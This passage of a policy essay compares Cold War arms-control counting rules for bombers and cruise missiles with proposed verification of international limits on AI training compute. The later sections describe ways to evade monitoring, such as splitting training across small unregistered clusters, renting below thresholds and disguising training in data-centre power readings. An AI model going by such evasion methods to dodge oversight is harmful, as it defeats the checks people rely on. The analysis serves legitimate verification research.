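If the United States had equipped 160 B-52Hs for 20 missiles each, they would have counted as 1,700 warheads (1,500 for the first 150 aircraft and 20 for each of the other 10), although they could have carried 3,200 missiles. Some B-52Hs were equipped for only 12, but any B-52H above the first 150 would still have counted as 20 unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. This was the same as SALT II's attributed-load rule, but it applied to only a small part of the force.

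A heavy bomber equipped for nuclear bombs or short-range missiles, but not for long-range ALCMs, counted as one warhead however many weapons it carried. The negotiators heavily undercounted slow weapons and undercounted ballistic missile warheads less, if at all. An American ALCM carrier counted as nine more warheads than an ordinary bomber, and a Soviet one as seven more. This difference mattered to a country near its limit of 6,000 warheads, so each side had a reason to care which bombers were equipped for long-range ALCMs.

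### One airframe, two warheads: the AGM-86B and AGM-86C

When Carter signed SALT II, the United States was developing a nuclear ALCM, the AGM-86B, for the B-52. Its full-scale development version first flew in June 1979, and Boeing had delivered all 1,715 missiles by 1986, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-86 Air-Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM)*. In June 1986 Boeing began converting some of them into the conventional AGM-86C by replacing their nuclear warheads with high explosive.

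The two missiles looked alike and worked in much the same way, but differed mainly in range. The Oklahoma City Air Logistics Center's *AGM-86B Air Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM) Security Classification Guide* (1997) gives the nuclear version a nominal range of 2,500 kilometres. According to *AGM-86 Air-Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM)*, a profile by the American think tank CSIS, the conventional AGM-86C's heavier explosive payload reduced its range to 1,200 kilometres. That was still twice the 600 kilometres that made a missile long-range.

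Both versions would therefore have counted under SALT II. START I appears to have led to the same result because of its cut-off date for first flight tests, the end of 1988. If the AGM-86C was a variant of the same type as the AGM-86B, that type had flown from a heavy bomber nearly a decade before the cut-off. If it was a separate type, its first test probably still came too early, since one account says it entered service in January 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives January 1991 instead, which would leave the date of the first test uncertain but would make no difference if the two missiles were the same type. So the AGM-86C counted as a long-range nuclear ALCM even though it had no nuclear warhead, and no inspection could have exempted it.

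The treaty's published documents do not make this explicit. A list of START I photographs on the Federation of American Scientists website names the AGM-86B and the newer AGM-129 as the American long-range nuclear ALCMs and has no entry for the conventional AGM-86C. Secrecy may be the reason, because the Air Force did not reveal the AGM-86C until 1992, after the treaty was signed.

This rule placed little burden on the United States. START I attributed warheads to bombers and not to missiles, so a B-52H already equipped for the AGM-86B counted as ten warheads whether it carried nuclear missiles, conventional ones or none. Storing the AGM-86C at a base for conventional bombers would have been a violation, but the Air Force could fly it from the B-52 bases that already had the AGM-86B. CSIS records 35 launches in the Gulf War of 1991, before the treaty, and 459 more against Iraq and Serbia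 between 1996 and 2003, while the treaty was in force. The Air Force announced in December 2019 that it had retired the last AGM-86C.

The burden of a counting rule depends on what it counts. Because the ceiling applied to bombers, the United States could use a cruise missile in four conventional campaigns even though it officially counted as nuclear. A ceiling on the missiles themselves would have forced the United States to give up a nuclear missile for each conventional one it kept.

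### Detecting the warhead itself

All these rules identified a missile by its design, history or location. Inspectors could also look for radiation from the nuclear material. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays and uranium-235 gives off gamma rays, but high explosive gives off neither. Unlike a fin or a painted stripe, this radiation comes from the part of the weapon that the treaty is meant to restrict.

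The difficulty is distance. Radiation from a small source spreads out, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance:

intensity ∝ 1 / distance²

A detector ten metres from a warhead receives a hundredth of the radiation it would receive at one metre. At 300 kilometres, a typical height for a photographic satellite, about one part in 90 billion would reach it through empty space, and the atmosphere would absorb nearly all of that. SALT II's national technical means therefore could not have detected a warhead by its radiation, however good the sensors.

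The method became practical once inspectors were on site. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a similar first stage, and a closed canister could hide either one. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could check which missile was inside by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside the canister.

In July 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged a test on a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea near Yalta. American physicists placed a germanium detector on the outside of the missile's launch tube, close to the warhead. Such a detector measures the energy of each gamma ray, which can identify the material because different radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at different energies. The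 readings showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The physicists estimated that the same instrument could probably have identified them from about four metres away.

Soviet scientists instead flew neutron detectors past the ship on a helicopter and detected the warhead from tens of metres away. Neutron counting works at longer range than gamma-ray measurement but gives less information, since it shows that something is emitting neutrons without identifying what. Having less information can be an advantage in a treaty, because a detailed gamma-ray measurement may reveal secrets about a warhead's design.

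The experiment showed that a detector could find a real warhead through its launch tube, but it was a much weaker test of whether inspectors could catch cheating, because the crew was cooperating, the Americans knew where to put their instrument, and nobody had tried to hide the radiation. Lead or another dense metal absorbs gamma rays, especially the low-energy ones from uranium-235, and hydrogen-rich materials slow neutrons so that other materials can absorb them. A cruise missile has little spare room for shielding, but a launch tube or storage container can have more.

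Inspectors could respond by sending gamma rays through a missile and measuring what came out. Heavy shielding would then be suspicious, because it would make the missile more opaque than a conventional one should be. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a study for Congress, included a comparison of how gamma rays pass through simulated conventional and nuclear missiles.

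Inspectors could thus tell nuclear from conventional warheads directly only if the nuclear ones had a physical signature that the conventional ones lacked, and if inspectors could get close enough to detect it. Plutonium gave off radiation in 1979 just as it did in 1989, but in 1979 inspectors did not have the access they needed to detect it. Access alone would not be enough to verify limits on AI if permitted and restricted computing left the same traces.

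### Why sea-launched missiles stayed outside the treaty

Through most of the START negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, and the United States refused. American officials said that the missiles were not strategic weapons and that limits on them were "inherently unverifiable". The second claim is striking because the *Slava* experiment had found a warhead on this kind of missile.

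Part of the reason is that the detector could check only missiles that inspectors had already found, so it could not show that there were no others in a depot, a submarine or a ship's magazine. The US Navy also did not want foreign inspectors aboard. Its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and a successful inspection would have revealed whether it did.

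The two governments settled on parallel declarations, which they exchanged on the day they signed START I. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, each would announce every year the maximum number of long-range nuclear sea-launched missiles it planned to deploy in each of the following five years. Neither would deploy more than 880. The declarations were politically but not legally binding.

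The limit of 880 constrained very little. It was larger than any existing or planned American inventory, and it covered only missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each country could keep any number ashore. Conventional missiles did not count, although the countries had not agreed on a way to tell them from nuclear ones.

The United States wanted the declarations to include nuclear missiles with ranges below 600 kilometres, which could threaten American coastal targets and which only the Soviet Union had in large numbers. The Soviet side insisted on a 600-kilometre minimum and cited the protocol to SALT II as a precedent, even though the protocol was meant to be temporary and had never entered into force. The Joint Chiefs had warned that the protocol would set precedents like this. The two sides compromised by confidentially exchanging figures for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600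 kilometres.

The Office of Technology Assessment examined what a legally binding limit would have needed and concluded that no monitoring system would detect hidden stockpiles of nuclear missiles or small numbers of secret deployments. Monitoring could still force a cheating country to do everything at secret sites, which would be harder and riskier. The United States could track routine deployments at sea, perhaps with inspections aboard ships, but would have great difficulty detecting preparations to load illegal missiles. National technical means alone would be of little use at any stage.

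One possible remedy is for inspectors to tag each missile that passes a radiation check with a label that is hard to copy or move. Any untagged missile found later is then a violation, without inspectors having to look inside. But tagging works only if every legal missile has to pass through a place where inspectors are waiting. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the lack of such choke points as a particular problem with sea-launched missiles. Bombers posed much less of a problem because they had to operate from a few large air bases.

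A country could still convert a conventional missile to a nuclear one after it was tagged. The Office of Technology Assessment identified two ways to design a missile for secret conversion. The maker could allow the whole warhead and its associated systems to be exchanged, or could build a conventional warhead that would accept nuclear components. By unclassified accounts, no American or Soviet long-range sea-launched missile of the time had either feature, though some shorter-range Soviet anti-ship missiles could reportedly carry either kind of warhead. The office thought a ban on convertible designs was probably necessary for any future agreement but far from sufficient. It also thought a modest research programme would be needed to find out whether engineers could design a missile that was verifiably impossible to convert.

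The immediate problem then shrank without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, including all its nuclear Tomahawks. Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal in early October. Neither withdrawal included special verification arrangements.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a few tens or even hundreds of secret cruise missiles would change little while each country still had thousands of strategic weapons. The same number would matter much more if those totals became very small. Whether a government can tell two payloads apart well enough therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on its instruments.

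### New START's simpler rule for bombers

START I expired in December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010. It allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads each.

For ballistic missiles, New START replaced attributed loads with the number of warheads aboard, which inspectors could check on individual missiles. For bombers, it moved further from actual loads by counting each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The number attributed to a B-52H equipped for 20 nuclear ALCMs fell from 20 under SALT II to ten under START I, for the first 150 aircraft, and to one under New START.

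One practical reason for the low figure was that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so a count of actual loads would have been almost zero. But the rule also made the treaty's warhead total a poor guide to what the bombers could deliver in a war. The distinction between nuclear and conventional cruise missiles became mostly irrelevant to the total, since neither kind added to a bomber's count.

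The count depended instead on whether the bomber itself could deliver nuclear weapons. A country could remove an aircraft from the count by converting it to conventional use, and inspectors could examine the converted aircraft. They could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. The United States converted all its B-1Bs and 41 of its B-52Hs. Russia later complained that it could not confirm that the converted B-52Hs were unable to carry nuclear weapons. Inspectors could see the changes to the aircraft, but the two governments still disagreed about whether those changes proved a loss of capability.

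Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

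## Counting AI compute whatever it is used for

SALT II counted the aircraft that carried cruise missiles, whether the missiles had nuclear or conventional warheads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to count every large collection of chips, whatever it is used for. Such a rule looks practical for the biggest data centres, which are hard to hide. It would be much less reliable for small clusters, and developers would need fewer chips each year to train an equally capable model. The rule would also burden civilians far more than the cruise missile rule did.

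### Chips, clusters and operations

An agreement could count chips, clusters or training operations. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, but a single chip cannot train a large model in any useful time. A cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job, is the closest match to a bomber. It occupies a building, draws a lot of electricity and limits how much its owner can compute in a month. Training operations are closest to the danger, but they can't be photographed, so a monitor has to reconstruct the total from records or calculate the most that the cluster could have performed.

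SALT II counted bombers and let each country keep as many cruise missiles in depots as it liked. That was tolerable because the missiles needed aircraft, which took years to build. Loose chips are a greater worry because an owner with servers, cables, cooling and a power supply could probably turn a warehouse of them into a cluster much faster than an air force could acquire bombers. A treaty on clusters would therefore need some record of the chips as well.

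The main laws in force in December 2026 count the operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, although it can argue that the model should not be classified this way. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will use the same threshold when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

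These laws attach duties to large models but do not cap their size, and they rely on developers to add up their own operations. Companies usually keep those figures secret for competitive reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The European law also exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes, the systems a rival government would particularly want to count.

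### A draft treaty that counts all three

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the work of four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They want to stop anyone from building an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits on training:

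- A run of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- A run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless the coalition granted an exception.
- Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The post-training limit mainly concerns models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters saw no way to stop people from using these models, so they tried to limit how much people could modify them.

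The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They limit the number of computing operations instead, because a number leaves less to argue about than a description. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

To enforce the limits on operations, the draft would require any "covered chip cluster" to be registered, meaning any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count, and so would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. All covered clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection.

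As in SALT II, whether equipment counts depends on what it could do. The drafters found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so any set of chips that someone could configure to train or run AI counts once it exceeds the size limit.

### From cluster size to training limits

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. The formula for the size of a training run can be turned round to give the time a cluster needs. For H100s running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, it becomes:

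seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

By this calculation, 16 chips would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, while ten thousand chips would take three days.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
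| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The drafters' own estimate for 16 chips is shorter, at 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume the chips run at half their full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their definition counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who uses 8-bit numbers can finish the same number of operations sooner but isn't allowed any more of them.

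Two years is long enough to discourage most people, but the post-training limit is easier to break. Under the drafters' assumptions, 16 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone could commit a serious violation on a cluster too small to require registration. The drafters say the registration threshold might have to fall to eight H100s, but that would only double the time needed.

Another gap is that the draft limits each run without specifying, in its definitions or its article on training, whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they are not, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, call that run finished and begin another. The European and Californian laws avoid this by counting the combined computation that goes into a model.

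The table also shows that the comparison with bombers fails for large clusters. SALT II could treat each bomber as carrying its attributed load because the treaty permitted a certain number of loaded bombers. A data centre with 10,000 chips, counted at full capacity, could break the draft's ban twice a week. Inspectors can use the register to locate the data centre, but its registration doesn't show that the owner is complying. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuous access to every declared site, which is much more access than SALT II's satellite monitoring required.

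### Building the inventory

SALT II's data base began with weapons that both sides could photograph, but chips are small and owners can move them, so an inventory of chips would have to begin at the factory. This is more feasible because few companies make the essential parts, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

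Investigators could use production records to estimate how many chips should exist, then follow sales records to their owners. The chips still missing would be:

unaccounted for = produced − verifiably destroyed − declared

Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors certified its destruction, much as a mothballed B-52 did under SALT II.

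A small error in a large inventory could still matter. Suppose factories had made five million H100-equivalents and investigators accounted for 99% of them. The missing 50,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 58 days if someone assembled them in one place. The drafters also say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

How easily those chips could be found depends on how many their owner keeps at one site. The drafters think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with about 10,000 from their size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the 10^24 limit in a month, so the draft bans training runs that its drafters are not confident they could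 detect from outside. To find the smaller sites, they would rely on police powers, sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers, methods that work best when the host government wants to find the chips.

New chips are easier to control than old ones. The draft would have monitors follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and it would halt production at any factory where they could not. The INF Treaty is a precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the larger vehicles leaving. The drafters concede that a chip's appearance reveals little about its function, but they think experts could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. They also note that China is developing its own supply chain, so a complete inventory would need records from factories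 that Western governments cannot audit today.

### Smuggled chips and split training

A smuggled chip appears in the production figures but not on any register, so investigators would know it was missing but not where it had gone. The United States has struggled with this problem even though it has legal power over the exporters. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), in November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The rule excludes qualifying American-owned buyers, but exporters have to report those sales.

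*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that member governments normally refuse to export AI chips to countries outside the agreement, but make only "reasonable efforts" to track sales of loose chips within it. The paper discusses registering every sale but says that few loose chips would probably remain once investigators had catalogued the clusters. That seems optimistic if a government is helping to hide them.

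A developer could also divide a training run among many small clusters. A hundred unregistered sets of 16 chips contain 1,600 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together as efficiently as one cluster. They would be less efficient, because chips must exchange large amounts of data during training and the links between separate sites are slower than those within one. But a run that took five times as long would still finish in three months.

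The draft tries to prevent this in several ways. The 25-gigabit limit restricts the links between sites. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, makes it harder to fit a large model on each small set of chips. If separate sets work together on a job, the draft counts them as one cluster, however slow the links between them.

An inspector can check memory and cables, but whether two sites are cooperating depends on how they are used. SALT II's negotiators avoided questions about use because they could not answer them with satellites. The rule against joint work may be necessary here, but verifying it would depend on network records or an informant, and a government that hid the chips would presumably hide that evidence too.

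### Renting chips in another country

A treaty with national ceilings on AI compute would need to specify which country's total includes each cluster. A bomber belongs to one air force, but a cluster in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company, contain American chips and be used for a month to train a model for a Chinese customer.

American export controls were first based on where the chips went and who bought them. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. That requirement predated the wider chip rules that BIS had stopped enforcing (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else had bought, a gap that the rule of November 2026 addressed. BIS (2026)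 described the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, that many H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

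The rule therefore depends on a data centre's capacity and who its customers are, whatever they use the chips for. It adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one unit, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among several buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips.

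A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. Each rental would be under the threshold, and whether the ten sites counted as linked could depend on what the customer did with them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending the government comments on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. The rule also depends on what suppliers know about the final customer. That may be enough for an export control, which can work by making evasion expensive, but a treaty partner would want better evidence.

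Rental would matter less under a treaty that limited training runs. If a run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal for everyone, inspectors at the data centre do not need to know the customer's nationality. For this reason, the draft allows outsiders to rent chips in member countries, although it suggests that members could ban such rentals if necessary. But the inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, a requirement that SALT II's approach was meant to avoid.

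Rented compute poses a further problem that bombers did not, because a customer who has trained a model on rented chips can download it and run it somewhere else. The November rule also formally abolished the American export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The controls now apply to the chips and the people who rent them.

### A load that keeps growing

SALT II's limits would have meant much the same in 1985 as in 1979, because a bomber had room for a certain number of missiles. The number of operations in a training run has no such fixed relation to the capability of the resulting model. Developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so the same 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

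Estimates of this effect differ, but all are large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues put the annual reduction at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

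If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can match a model that once took 10^24 FLOP with:

10^24 ÷ g^t FLOP

The table applies this to 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay off the draft's register.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed, threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed, sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
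| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |

At the faster rate, a run that was illegal when the treaty took effect would need no permission three years later. Converting chips to H100-equivalents does not help, because it corrects for faster chips but not for better methods. SALT II took six and a half years to negotiate, and in that time progress at the slower rate would cut the computation needed more than a thousandfold. Fujimoto and Benz cite a similar worry, that AI could advance while diplomats were still negotiating.

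A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that existing laws already have this problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported the figure. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10^26 threshold could miss some of the more capable models, and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

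Outside observers had been moving towards the same view. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models. This person thought that efficiency gains explained a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, and preferred limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over limits on compute alone.

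The news prompted an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether treaties based on compute could still work. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such treaties and gave the example of Plan A, a proposal to let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that one of the strongest had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that matching it would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the latest methods. A third user thought that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A and a pause in AI development could not last as long.

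Nesov's figures are guesses, but his point about scale is good. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, though two years of sixfold annual progress would reduce that to 80 days. The disclosure weakens laws that set their limit at 10^26 more than it weakens a treaty that sets it at 10^24, since a model could use far less than 10^26 and still be well above the treaty's limit.

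### Can the limits keep up?

One reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^25 after about 15 months to cover equally capable models. If they become three times more efficient each year, it would have to fall that far after about 25 months. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and 凤凰网 reports that it has proposed 10^25 since June 2026.

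Thresholds would be harder to change under a treaty than through legislation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the head of the coalition's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, and a government whose developers were ahead in efficient training would have a reason to use it.

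Falling thresholds also make violations harder to detect. With each reduction, smaller clusters can produce a forbidden result, and small clusters are the hardest for monitors to find. The drafters accept that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Another reply is to limit the chips. The draft would let the executive council cap annual production so that members could replace old chips and expand a little, but not build up a reserve before leaving the agreement. This is closer to SALT II than a limit on training is, because it limits the number of carriers, in this case chips. But the existing chips would still produce better models as methods improved.

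The drafters therefore propose to restrict research on more efficient methods. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement would prohibit some research outright. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If this worked, annual efficiency gains would shrink and the thresholds would last longer. The published growth rates describe companies that could experiment freely on enormous clusters, so a ban on large runs might slow progress by itself.

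This is probably the only one of the three replies that addresses the cause, but it goes far beyond counting. SALT II did not restrict Soviet engineers' ideas for better engines. A treaty that must control ideas to keep its numbers meaningful loses much of the simplicity that made counting carriers attractive.

### What counting everything would cost

SALT II's rule mainly burdened military planners, but AI chips are already widely used for civilian work. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register one, but a university, a hospital group or a medium-sized software company might easily have to.

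Most owners could tolerate registration alone. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay in place and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A registered cluster could stay in everyday use, as the AGM-86C could under START I.

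To train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, a company would have to show the coalition its code and data, then wait for both American and Chinese inspectors to sign off. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete about 3,000 runs of that size in 90 days. The data might include medical records, bank details or trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and requires a log of what they look at, but the company would still have to show its work to officials of a rival country. Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars could reduce the burden if inspectors could tell which runs qualified.

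The drafters expect the agreement to cost industry and financial markets money, sacrifice some benefits of AI and risk leaks of sensitive information. They accept this because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Governments that consider the danger smaller will not accept as much. SALT II required smaller sacrifices in all these respects, and the United States still did not ratify it.

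Even much lighter rules have met resistance. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models and would help the richest laboratories by raising costs for smaller ones.

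McCandlish expects the opposite for his own company, Anthropic. He believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold would cover more of its models and affect it more than most developers. Both could be right, since a threshold can affect efficient leaders this year and small companies a few years later. A national law can protect small companies by exempting developers below a certain revenue, as California does for its heavier duties. A treaty could not safely do the same, because a government could place a secret project in a company with no revenue.

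A treaty could spare most civilians by setting its limits higher. For an unregistered cluster to need five years to complete a forbidden run, a ban at 10^24 FLOP requires registration above 16 H100s, a ban at 10^25 above 160, and a ban at 10^26 above 1,600. Few hospitals or universities have 1,600, and intelligence agencies would be more likely to find clusters of that size. But developers have already trained leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP. And if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the registration limit would have to fall from 1,600 chips to 44 within two years to give the same protection.

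## Exempting some AI computing from the count

Counting every large data centre would burden many civilians, so governments would want to exempt sites that do only permitted work. The obvious candidates are sites that run finished models (inference) but never train them. In 2026 researchers learned to distinguish inference from training quite well by measuring a chip's electrical current, though mostly in tests on a single chip. Nobody has shown that the operator of a whole data centre could prove to a hostile government that it does only inference. Exempting inference would also leave a gap, because reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model, consists largely of inference.

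### What would set an exempt site apart

SALT II required a functionally related observable difference (FROD) in some cases and accepted any visible difference in others. Data centres could have either kind. Chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so a site with no fast network between its chips would struggle to train a large model. An inspector who confirms that the network is missing therefore learns something about what the site can do. An "inference only" label in a register does not limit what the site can do, but it is still useful because it gives inspectors a definite claim to check and makes a false claim a violation.

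Training and inference are hard to tell apart by their equipment, because they run on the same chips and use much the same arithmetic. Many proposals therefore try to observe what the chips are doing. In inference, data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an update that changes them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference.

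*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that an operator's declared work follows the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared work. An exempt site would have to pass both tests, because an operator who truthfully reports a million customer requests may still be training a model on the remaining chips.

### Satellites and power meters

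Satellite images can show a site's size and cooling equipment, but a training site and an inference site of the same size look much alike. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement to six stronger methods. Satellite imaging is a mature technology, and a rival can learn little from it about the work inside a site, but for that reason it cannot support an exemption.

A meter on the site's power supply can help distinguish training from inference. In conventional large-scale training, all the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

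Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. Two readings a second were enough for their method to catch at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they tried, the most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well while using the disguise.

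A rival reading such a meter would learn how busy the site was but little about its models. However, the method has not been tested in a real data centre, and other computing jobs that repeat about once a second can cause false positives.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could miss. In words, their energy limit is:

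hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work

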